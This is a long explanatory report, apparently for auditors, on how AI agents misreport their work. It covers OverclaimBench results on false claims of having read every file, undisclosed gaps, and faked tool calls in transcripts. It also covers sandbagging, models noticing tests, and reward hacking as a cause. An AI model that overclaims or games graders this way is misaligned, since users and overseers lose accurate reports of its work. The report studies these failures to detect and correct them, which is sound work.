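The formulas produce part of this pattern by themselves. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and repair can't be positive. But the formulas don't force repair to be positive when the agent abandons its plan, so the drift seems real, though weaker than the correlation suggests. A ledger that starts as a list of planned steps could have the same fault, but the study covered only final messages.

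### OverclaimBench: testing one kind of claim

An agent's claim that "all tests pass" is difficult to check automatically because agents can run tests in many ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the claim that the agent read the files it had to review, which software can check much more easily. The paper's benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each requiring the agent to write a short brief for the user.

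| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service keeps full card numbers |
| Review of infrastructure settings | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | Software checks permission only for the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
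| Planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | A nightly backup fails but reports success |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Eight were proprietary models in their makers' own coding tools, and four were open-weight models in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts were neutral and asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. The proprietary models had room to read everything, because even the largest set of files would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among them.

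The test for whether an agent had read a file was lenient. Software counted a file as *touched* if a tool call returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. A search that returned one such line was enough, but a filename was not. An agent could therefore skim or search most of the material and still get credit for every file.

If an agent had missed any file, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the agent's final message, its saved brief and a list of the files it had and had not touched. The judge then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed a complete review. The judge did not have to work out from a log what the agent had done, which was the hardest part for the adjudicator in the coding-session study.

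Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each of the 774 incomplete runs, and it gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an overclaim or an undisclosed gap. Consistent verdicts could still be wrong, because the judge could misread a phrase the same way each time.

### What the agents left out

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. They overclaimed in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%, so their reports were misleading in about 80.4%. They admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%.

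| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Missed files and left the gap undisclosed | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but told the user it had read them all in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 said it had read all 221 files, "not a sample", but it had touched only 175. The defect it missed was in one of the other 46.

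Undisclosed gaps can be harder to spot because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its contents into the model's context, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A user would probably think the agent had reviewed all 221.

Brevity doesn't excuse these reports, because the prompt had asked about scope and an agent can admit a gap in one sentence. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and identified 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The benchmark also didn't penalize agents for choosing to read selectively. An agent that thought some files were unimportant could say it had only searched them, and the judge would count this as an admission.

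Every model misled the user in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but in different ways. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 runs and overclaimed in the other 36. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in only eight runs but left the gap undisclosed in 54. A test that counted only explicit falsehoods would make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest model in the study.

### Missed defects

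Unread files led to missed defects. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. Runs that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file.

Some of that difference may come from the mix of tasks. Runs in which agents admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where defects were hardest to find. The pooled rates for the other groups also mix easy and hard tasks, so the ratio of 1.8 is not purely the effect of leaving files unread. An admission changes what the user does next. A user who knows that 113 proofs are unread can send the agent back to them, while one who believes the review was complete may sign off.

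Agents also missed defects that they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved the proof. It then reported that it had checked every step and that each was justified, though the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

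OverclaimBench doesn't count that kind of false statement, because the agent did open the file. It also doesn't count exaggeration about how thoroughly an agent read. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of the lines, and the benchmark still classed the run as having complete coverage. The benchmark therefore probably undercounts false claims about reading.

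### Sharing the reading among subagents

An obvious way to make a long review less tedious for one agent is to divide the work. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times. In half of these runs, the agent had to give substantial parts of the work to subagents, which are agents that it starts and directs. In the other half, it had to do everything itself.

| Measure | No subagents | Subagents required |
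|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews much better, so it is clearly worth using for anyone who wants a good review. Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600, because many more reviews were complete. The last row looks like a loss of honesty, but it covers a smaller group of runs.

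Using subagents does make any remaining gap harder to see, because nearly all of the incomplete reviews produced this way failed to disclose that they were incomplete. With Claude Fable 5, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 64.9% without subagents to 100% with them, though only 22 reviews with subagents were incomplete. One possible reason is that the lead agent repeats what its subagents report. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them.

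### How far the rates generalise

The rates should not be applied to agent work in general. The benchmark has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues built them mainly by testing drafts on Claude Opus, which may have made the benchmark harder on Anthropic's models. They also chose large, nested folders with evidence spread over several files, partly because simpler material did not reliably produce overclaiming. An agent that fixes one bug in one file may well describe its work accurately.

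Inaccurate reports also occur outside the benchmark. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.58% of the episodes where an agent went against what the developer wanted. That figure is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it can't be compared with the 80.4%.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Smyth and colleagues tried to limit this by using ordinary-sounding prompts. They note that if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching, the true rates are higher than the measured ones.

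### Why agents overclaim

Losing track of what they have read could explain some of agents' false claims of a complete review when only a few files remain unread. It is a poor explanation for a case in which 239 of 240 proofs went unread, and Smyth and colleagues found false claims about equally common whether the agent had read under a tenth of the material or almost all of it. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to mislead once they had left files unread.

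Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations that concern training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The first explanation is that graders can't reliably tell finished work from a convincing report of it, so a model earns a high score for appearing to succeed. A report that lists a gap may score lower than one that lists everything as done. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the model meets the measure of success without doing what it was meant to measure.

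The second explanation, goal misgeneralisation, doesn't require a grader to reward any false report. Suppose every training task takes little enough work that the model always finishes it. Its reports of finishing are then always true, so "finish the work" and "say that the work is finished" earn the same reward. The model may learn the second goal, and nobody would notice until a user gave it a task that took much more work.

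The most direct evidence supports the first explanation. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about what it had done, and OpenAI, which could inspect the model's training, attributed them to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness.

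They give a more extreme example from an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tried ways to tamper with those transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. However, those agents were trying to cheat an evaluation, which is quite different from skipping files in a routine review.

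The evidence for goal misgeneralisation is more circumstantial. Simpler material did not reliably produce overclaiming, and the evaluation group METR found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. We would expect this pattern if false reports appeared only when real work took much more effort, but specification gaming would also produce it. A developer could try to tell the two apart by searching its training runs for false reports that earned high scores. Finding many would favour specification gaming, while goal misgeneralisation would be more plausible if there were almost none.

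The remedy depends on the answer. If graders reward false reports, they need to compare each report with the execution log. If agents' reports always matched their work in training, a better grader would change nothing on those tasks, and the developer would need to add longer tasks on which agents sometimes stop early. Smyth and colleagues add that many training methods give one score to an entire attempt. A false sentence in an otherwise successful run can then be reinforced along with the good work.

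### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which came out after that work, overclaimed in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6% of them.

This doesn't prove that the training had no effect, since nobody can compare these models with versions that never had it. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to having stopped early on one that was merely long. Still, whatever honesty the models learned about impossible tasks, they show little of it when they stop early on long ones.

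OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model writes a report after its main answer. In this *confession*, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one and why, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. The score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on the task can keep that reward and earn another for admitting it.

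OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess, so the share of lapses it failed to confess is higher. If it had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its lapses.

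Models might learn to fool the confession grader too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in a follow-up post, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, that honesty will usually be the easier way to get the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. When the model then has to confess, it could try another trick with a 50% chance of success, or it could point to the line of code where it cheated. The grader can easily verify that line, and if it accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly is the better strategy.

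An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had 12 words. In one letter, the first sentence with that label had 11. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the main answers. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

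Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training made little difference because its confessions were already mostly right. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which used models that deliberately underperform. Most of these cases were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

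For an auditor, a confession resembles a verification checklist that the model had a reason to fill in honestly. It could be useful at the end of the trial review, where the instructions it lists would include reading all 40 reports. But OpenAI found that most failures to confess happened when the model was confused or hadn't realised it had made a mistake, so an agent that doesn't notice the nine unread reports wouldn't confess to skipping them. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer people's questions honestly and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, and neither post tests confessions on long file reviews.

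### Newer models

Developers now measure false reports before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a coding test that counts misleading statements in the final response, including false claims about completed actions and verification. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements at four times Astra's rate. In a second test, the model needed a search tool that was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra.

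These are large improvements, and OpenAI measured them without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such deception. It chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates don't describe normal use. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Astra, and it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a folder of 240 proofs.

Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's blog, gives figures from Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In one test, the model had to summarise a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs (73.6%).

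Later Claude models make the trend harder to interpret. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompts that asked it to say things it knew were false. This differs from claiming that unfinished work is done, and a model could improve on one while getting worse on the other. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

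The gap between Fable 5's two results may have a simpler cause. A failed test leaves an error message in the session, where the model can see it when summarising. An unread file leaves no such message, so to notice the omission the agent has to compare the files it opened with the full list of files. Harness software can make that comparison from the execution log before the agent writes its report.

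## How are errors in an extraction table found?

An agent can open all 40 trial reports, describe its work truthfully and still enter wrong numbers in the extraction table. An auditor who checks only a sample of the cells against the reports needs to know which errors a quotation from a report can reveal and how much error a partial check can rule out.

### How a model fills the table

Software first converts each document to text and often passes only part of it to the model. *TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments. For each paper, the model gets the title, the abstract, the figure captions and a 3,000-character window around terms related to the experiment, usually about 15,000 characters in all. If the model reports a value as "not found", the value may be in a part of the paper it never received.

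The model's instructions list the columns, with a definition and a permitted format for each. For every cell, the model returns a value with a supporting quotation, or leaves the cell blank if the text doesn't give one. Ordinary software then checks the answers before saving them.

*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) gives figures for each outcome in a table of traits for some 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and pets. The model left 37.5% of the 10.8 million possible cells blank. The software accepted 53%, rejected 9.5% because the quotation wasn't in the source text, and rejected only 0.1% because the trait or value broke the format rules. Format rules can't catch much in the trial review either, since 121 and 112 are both valid numbers of participants.

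### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example in the trial review | Does the quotation expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 121 participants instead of 112 | Yes, if the agent copied the passage exactly |
| Right value in the wrong cell | The placebo group's result in the drug group's column | Only if the quotation includes the group's name |
| Invented value | A dropout rate that the report never gives | Usually, because no passage contains it |
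| Unit or definition error | Participants randomised, in a column for participants analysed | Only if the quotation includes the unit or definition, and the auditor compares it with the column's |
| Missed value | "Not reported", though an appendix gives the figure | No, because there is nothing to quote |
| Missing row | A second trial described in the same report | No, because there is no cell |

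Definition errors can badly distort an analysis. Suppose a report's results table gives a fall in blood pressure as "8.2 (1.2)" and, according to a footnote, the figures in brackets are standard errors. The agent enters 1.2 in a column for standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so in a group of 100 the standard deviation is 12. An average that weights trials by their precision would give this trial 100 times its proper weight. The quotation matches the report exactly, so an auditor would have to read the footnote to find the error.

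Misplaced values are also hard to spot because they do appear in the sources. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a table that a person had compiled from ten documents on planning policy, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check it. The model found 2 of the 39 errors. It missed a swap of two columns and a swap of rows, and it confirmed the misplaced entries as correct, citing page numbers that would have reassured anyone who didn't look them up. The model dates from 2024 and worked through five documents at a time, so its detection rate is weak evidence about current models.

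### Whether the quotation supports the value

Two members of Jacobson's team reviewed 334 of the 492 facts that the team's system had extracted from 33 papers. The system had marked 268 of these as supported.

| Reviewers' verdict on the "supported" facts | Number |
|---|---|
| Right value, sound quotation | 186 (69%) |
| Right value, defective quotation | 27 (10%) |
| Wrong field, too vague, or unsupported by the quotation | 55 (21%) |

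Some of the defective quotations came from a different passage, and others were paraphrases or joined fragments. The system also downgraded 45 facts to "ambiguous", mostly because it couldn't locate a quotation, and 18 of those were correct values that the model had failed to cite. A missing quotation is therefore a good reason to check a cell but weak evidence that the value is wrong.

Jacobson and colleagues also had the same model check, in a separate pass, whether each stored passage supported its value. The model flagged 32 of the 69 wrong values and 30 of the 224 correct ones. An auditor who read only the flagged cells would have missed more than half of the errors.

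The team then rewrote the instructions to require a short exact quotation for every fact and a record of which material each value belonged to. After a new run on the same papers, one reviewer checked a random sample and found 56 of 59 facts correct with sound quotations. The improvement from 69% to 95% is partly due to sampling, because the first review had started with facts the software had flagged. In both remaining value errors, the model had put real text in the wrong field. In one, it had stored an applied strain as the form of the sample.

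An exact quotation can also fail to support the whole claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions using medical guidelines and to support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best models reached 72% to 78% for full support. Another model judged the support, after the researchers had validated its judgments against people's.

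Most of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the guidelines often contained the missing part. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported sentences for Opus 5 rose to 85.1%. A table cell makes a narrower claim than a sentence, which can make several points, but the cell's quotation still has to identify the group, the time point and the unit.

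Software can check that each quotation appears in the source, and it should do so again on the finished table. Wang's pipeline had a filter to reject any quotation that didn't appear word for word in the source, but a later check of all 5.4 million saved rows with quotations found an exact match for only 90.12%. Even an exact quotation can be wrong, because another language model had written the source texts. If that model got a species' adult size wrong, the table will repeat the mistake.

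### Comparisons with human extraction

Medical researchers have the most experience with this problem. A systematic review collects and combines the studies on a question, and people normally extract the data by hand. There are still few good comparisons of human and model extraction. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews* searched in May 2026 for comparisons published since January 2025 and found seven that met its criteria.

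Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods of data extraction in six ongoing reviews, with 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one arm, versions of Claude up to 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a person verified the results. In the other, people did all the work. The two methods gave matching data for 77.2% of items. Where they differed, adjudicators checked the publications without knowing which method had produced which value. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, breaks the errors down by type.

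| Share of all items | Model, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| All incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors only | 2.5% | 2.7% |

A major error is one that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrects it. The difference in major errors is small enough to be due to chance. The model-assisted method was at least no worse overall, but its 9.0% error rate was measured after a person had verified the model's work. The most common errors in both arms were omissions, which can't be found by checking a quotation. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, also found that models usually gave correct values but often left out key information.

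The assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, from 125 minutes to 84. The saving varied a lot between reviews, and in the nerve block review the assisted method took longer (85 minutes against 60). In a small randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people took 27.5 minutes with a model's help and 34.5 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

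The human reference standard also contains errors. Gartlehner cites earlier studies that found error rates of 34% to 36% when one person extracts the data alone, 16% to 24% when a second person verifies it, and 14% to 16% when two people extract it independently. Gartlehner's adjudicators corrected the human errors they found in the reference. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues found that the research tool Elicit extracted more than the human reviewer in 29.3% of cases. A study that treats the human table as complete could count this extra data as mistakes.

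Errors that both methods share are harder to correct, because adjudicators normally look only at disagreements. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a plan for a comparison on 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, states that nobody will check matching items against the reference standard. If the person and the model both enter 160 for trial 8 when the correct answer is 148, nobody will catch the error.

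### Agreement between two models

A hospital group that can't spare two people could have two models fill the table separately and check only the cells where the models differ. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes a test with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus in which accuracy was 94% where the two agreed, compared with about 80% for single models. Invented values fell from roughly 2.5% to 0.25%. Two models are unlikely to invent the same number, but they may well misread a sentence in the same way.

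Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, tested newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on eight studies of repeat knee surgery in children and adolescents, with 48 fields per study and 384 in total. Two medical students had extracted the data independently and settled their differences, and a surgical resident had verified the result. The resident then graded the models' uncorrected answers. The models took 27 and 36 minutes and together cost $3.22.

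Both models were fully correct in 315 fields (82%), partly correct in 28, and incorrect in 15. The abstract says at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, but the counts in the paper's results table add up to 339.

In 69 fields, at least one model gave an answer that was not fully correct. The paper reports 342 fields in which the models gave the same correct or partly correct response, so at least 27 of the matching responses were incomplete. Someone who checked only the disagreements would have looked at no more than 42 of the 69 fields. Many of the partial answers lacked only a detail such as a range or a percentage, though a missing range could matter if the review needed it.

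Larger studies of multiple-choice tests show that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed a question tended to pick the same wrong option.

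These rates don't carry over directly, because a table cell has far more possible wrong values than a multiple-choice question. But trial reports also contain tempting wrong answers, such as the number of participants randomised when the column is for the number analysed. How often two models make the same errors also depends on the pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on a set of difficult science questions. On its scale of shared wrong answers from 0 to 1, one pair scored 0.465 and another 0.021. An auditor should choose models with few known errors in common and still check some of the cells on which they agree.

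### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the 600 cells at random, compares each with its report and finds no errors. The table could still contain quite a few. If it has *D* wrong cells, the chance that all of them lie among the 540 unchecked cells is

(540/600) × (539/599) × (538/598) × …, with *D* factors.

The chance of a clean sample is 5.4% if 27 cells are wrong and 4.9% if 28 are. At 95% confidence, the clean sample therefore rules out 28 or more wrong cells, but not 27, which would be an error rate of 4.5%.

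| Cells checked, all correct | Time at two minutes each | Number of wrong cells excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 hours | 28 or more |
| 120 | 4 hours | 14 or more |
| 240 | 8 hours | 6 or more |
| 600 | 20 hours | 1 or more |

If one of the 60 sampled cells is wrong, the sample rules out only a total of 45 or more errors in the table. These limits hold only if the checker notices every error in the cells they read.

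For a very large table, the limit on the error *rate* depends almost entirely on the sample size. In an audit of 100 of Wang's rows, the quotation supported the value in every row, and Wang calculates a lower bound of 96.3% on the share of supported rows. The audit excluded traits that affect safety, such as toxicity, which left over 5 million rows. About 187,000 of these could fail the same test and still be within the bound.

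The calculation works only if every cell has the same chance of selection. An auditor who checks the first four rows also reads 60 cells, but learns nothing about trials that the agent reached late in a long session. If the agent picks the cells, it may pick the ones with the clearest quotations. The auditor should draw the sample with a random number generator after the agent has finished the table, and include cells marked "not reported". Those cells take longer than two minutes each to check, because the auditor has to search the whole report for a value that may not be there.

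### Important columns and missing rows

Even a proper random sample can miss a few errors that change the result. The sample will contain about four of the 40 cells in the column for the change in blood pressure. If five cells in that column are wrong, the sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. Checking the whole column takes 80 minutes, which is worth doing for the numbers behind the main finding.

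Errors also cluster in certain columns. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned participant numbers. In most cases, the model had failed to work out a number that the report gave only indirectly. An auditor who finds several mistakes in one column of a random sample should check the rest of that column. Li and colleagues recommend three levels of automation, depending on how complex the data are and how much harm an error could do.

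Checking a sample of cells can't reveal a missing row. Comparing the table with the folder listing will show whether the agent skipped a whole report, but if a report describes two trials and the agent recorded only the first, the number of files still matches the number of rows. To find the missing trial, the auditor has to draw reports at random, list the trials in each one without looking at the table, and then check that each trial has a row. If nine of the 40 reports contain an unrecorded trial, reading ten random reports gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

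### Entering a correction

Suppose the auditor finds the 121 for trial 31 and types 112 over it. The cell is now right, but the total number of participants is still nine too high, and any average that weights trials by size still uses the old number. The auditor should instead supersede the old cell with a new version that gives the quotation, the reason for the change, their name and the date. A script should then recalculate every result that used the cell.

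This works only if the record lists each result's inputs and the script reads them from the table, not from typed-in copies. Jacobson and colleagues built their analysis software this way. When they changed a setting in a test, the software recomputed the calculations that depended on it and reused the rest. If a step fails, the software blocks everything that depends on that step, so an old total can't be mistaken for a new one.

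After a table is corrected, a script can't recalculate a written conclusion such as "the drug worked better in larger trials". The ledger entry for that claim should go back to "open" until someone has checked the claim against the new figures, because a model given the corrected table might not change its conclusion.

Correcting a definition error may mean extracting a whole column again, which can change cells that were already right. Wang keeps each model version's values side by side, and where more than one version existed, 26.5% of the values differed. After a second run, Jacobson and colleagues kept an earlier verdict only if the new fact matched the old one closely enough in value and citation. They kept 141 verdicts, 47 of them on identical values. The hospital group would also have to recheck any cell whose value had changed since a person last approved it.

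## Does a completed checklist show that the checks were done?

The agent in the trial review wrote "Participant numbers compared with the results section in all 40 reports: passed" in its verification checklist. "Passed" could come from a program that ran a test, a second model that inspected the work, or the agent itself. An auditor who has only the checklist can't tell which, and the three differ greatly in strength as evidence.

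### Three ways an item gets its tick

A *computed item* gets its mark from a test that software runs. For the item "every report in the folder has a row", a script compares the folder listing with the extraction table and writes the result. A pass proves that the test ran and gave that result on the files at that time. It doesn't prove that the test checks everything the item describes, since a script that only looks for 40 filenames would pass a table with 40 rows that are empty apart from the filenames. The mark also goes out of date when the agent next changes the table, unless the harness runs the script again.

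A *judged item* is one that a second agent marks. For example, a script can't check that "each quotation supports the value beside it", because that requires understanding the quotation. A pass shows that another model looked at some evidence and accepted it. The mark means little if that model saw only a summary of the work, or if it is the same model as the worker and misreads the same sentences.

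A *self-ticked item* is one ticked by the agent that did the work. The tick may well be accurate, but it proves only that the agent wrote it. In OverclaimBench, some agents falsely claimed to have read every file, and they would probably have ticked "all files read" too.

If the agent runs a script and then types "passed" itself, the item is self-ticked, even though the script may have run a real test. An evidence pointer to the tool call lets the auditor find the script's output in the execution log.

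When agents stop, they also tick an implied last item, "the task is finished", and they can be wrong. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act as patient advocates, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and 219 ended at the limit on actions. Nearly all the agents that finished early had done some of the work. Two blinded reviewers labelled the agents' closing summaries, and of the 717 that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Runs were incomplete mainly because agents never found the route to the remaining work, so some of these false claims may come from agents that didn't know anything was missing.

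Anthropic's *best practices* page for Claude Code recommends giving the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite or a script that compares output with a stored example. Without one, according to the page, the agent's only signal to stop is that the work "looks done".

### Anthropic's list of 200 features

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described a harness for building large web applications over many sessions, using a copy of the claude.ai chat site as its example. Without the harness, agents failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. In other projects, an agent in a later session saw that much of the application already worked and declared the job done.

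The harness therefore starts with an initializer agent, which expands the user's request into a list of over 200 features. The list is in JSON, a plain-text format with named fields. One entry has the description "New chat button creates a fresh conversation" and five steps for testing it, from opening the main interface to verifying that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer sets the last field, "passes", to false for every feature, so a forgotten feature stays marked as failing.

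The initializer also creates a progress file, where agents log their work, and a git repository, which keeps successive versions of the code. In each later session, an agent reads both, makes some progress, and leaves the code ready for another developer to take over.

The coding agents are instructed to change only the "passes" field and not to remove or edit the tests. Anthropic preferred JSON to Markdown, a simple format for text documents, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file. AI Engineer (2026), in a write-up of a conference talk on the design, notes that the format doesn't itself prevent destructive edits, so an agent can still break the rule. Engineers could enforce it by having the harness compare the list before and after each session and reject any change outside that field.

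The coding agents could follow the rule and still set "passes" to true too early. According to *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, they often marked features complete without testing them from end to end. They would run unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately, and miss interface failures that any user would have noticed. Anthropic responded by having the agents test the application in a browser, as a user would.

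For the "New chat" entry, the agent now has to click the button and look at the result, and an auditor can search the log for the click. This is much better evidence, but the agent that wrote the code still interprets the browser test and ticks the item.

### A contract and a separate evaluator

In the successor that Anthropic published in March 2026, another agent marks the work. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator writes the code in stages called sprints. An evaluator then clicks through the running application, tests its interface and database, and grades the sprint against several criteria, each with a minimum score. If the work falls below any minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets detailed feedback.

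Before the generator writes code for a sprint, it has to agree on a contract with the evaluator. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until both accept it. In one run that built a program for making retro video games, the contract for the third of ten sprints had 27 criteria covering the level editor. If the generator chose its tests after writing the code, it could choose ones the code already passed.

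The engineer gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent. Its application looked reasonable, but characters in the game didn't respond to input, and nothing on the screen showed why. The harness produced a playable game but cost over 20 times as much. The comparison covers only one run of each design, and the harness had a planner as well as an evaluator, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the checking.

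The engineer had separated the two roles because agents overrate their own work. But the evaluator was also lenient at first and tended to test superficially, so the engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times. A "passed" from before these rewrites is much weaker evidence than one from after them, but the two look the same in the checklist. A checklist with judged items should therefore name the evaluator and the version of its instructions.

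Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints, and the evaluator graded the app at the end of the build instead of after each sprint. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for work the model could do reliably alone, but it was still useful on harder work. In a four-hour run that built a music production program, the evaluator rated the app as strong but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The button would have passed a checklist item that only required it to respond to a click.

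### StructAgent's completion auditor

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, go further in preventing the worker from marking its own work. Their system operates desktop and web applications. At the start, a model turns the user's request and the first screen into a short list of required outcomes, each marked as pending. A planner then chooses the next step and an actor carries it out, but only a verifier can change an outcome's status. The verifier can also withdraw an earlier mark if new evidence contradicts it.

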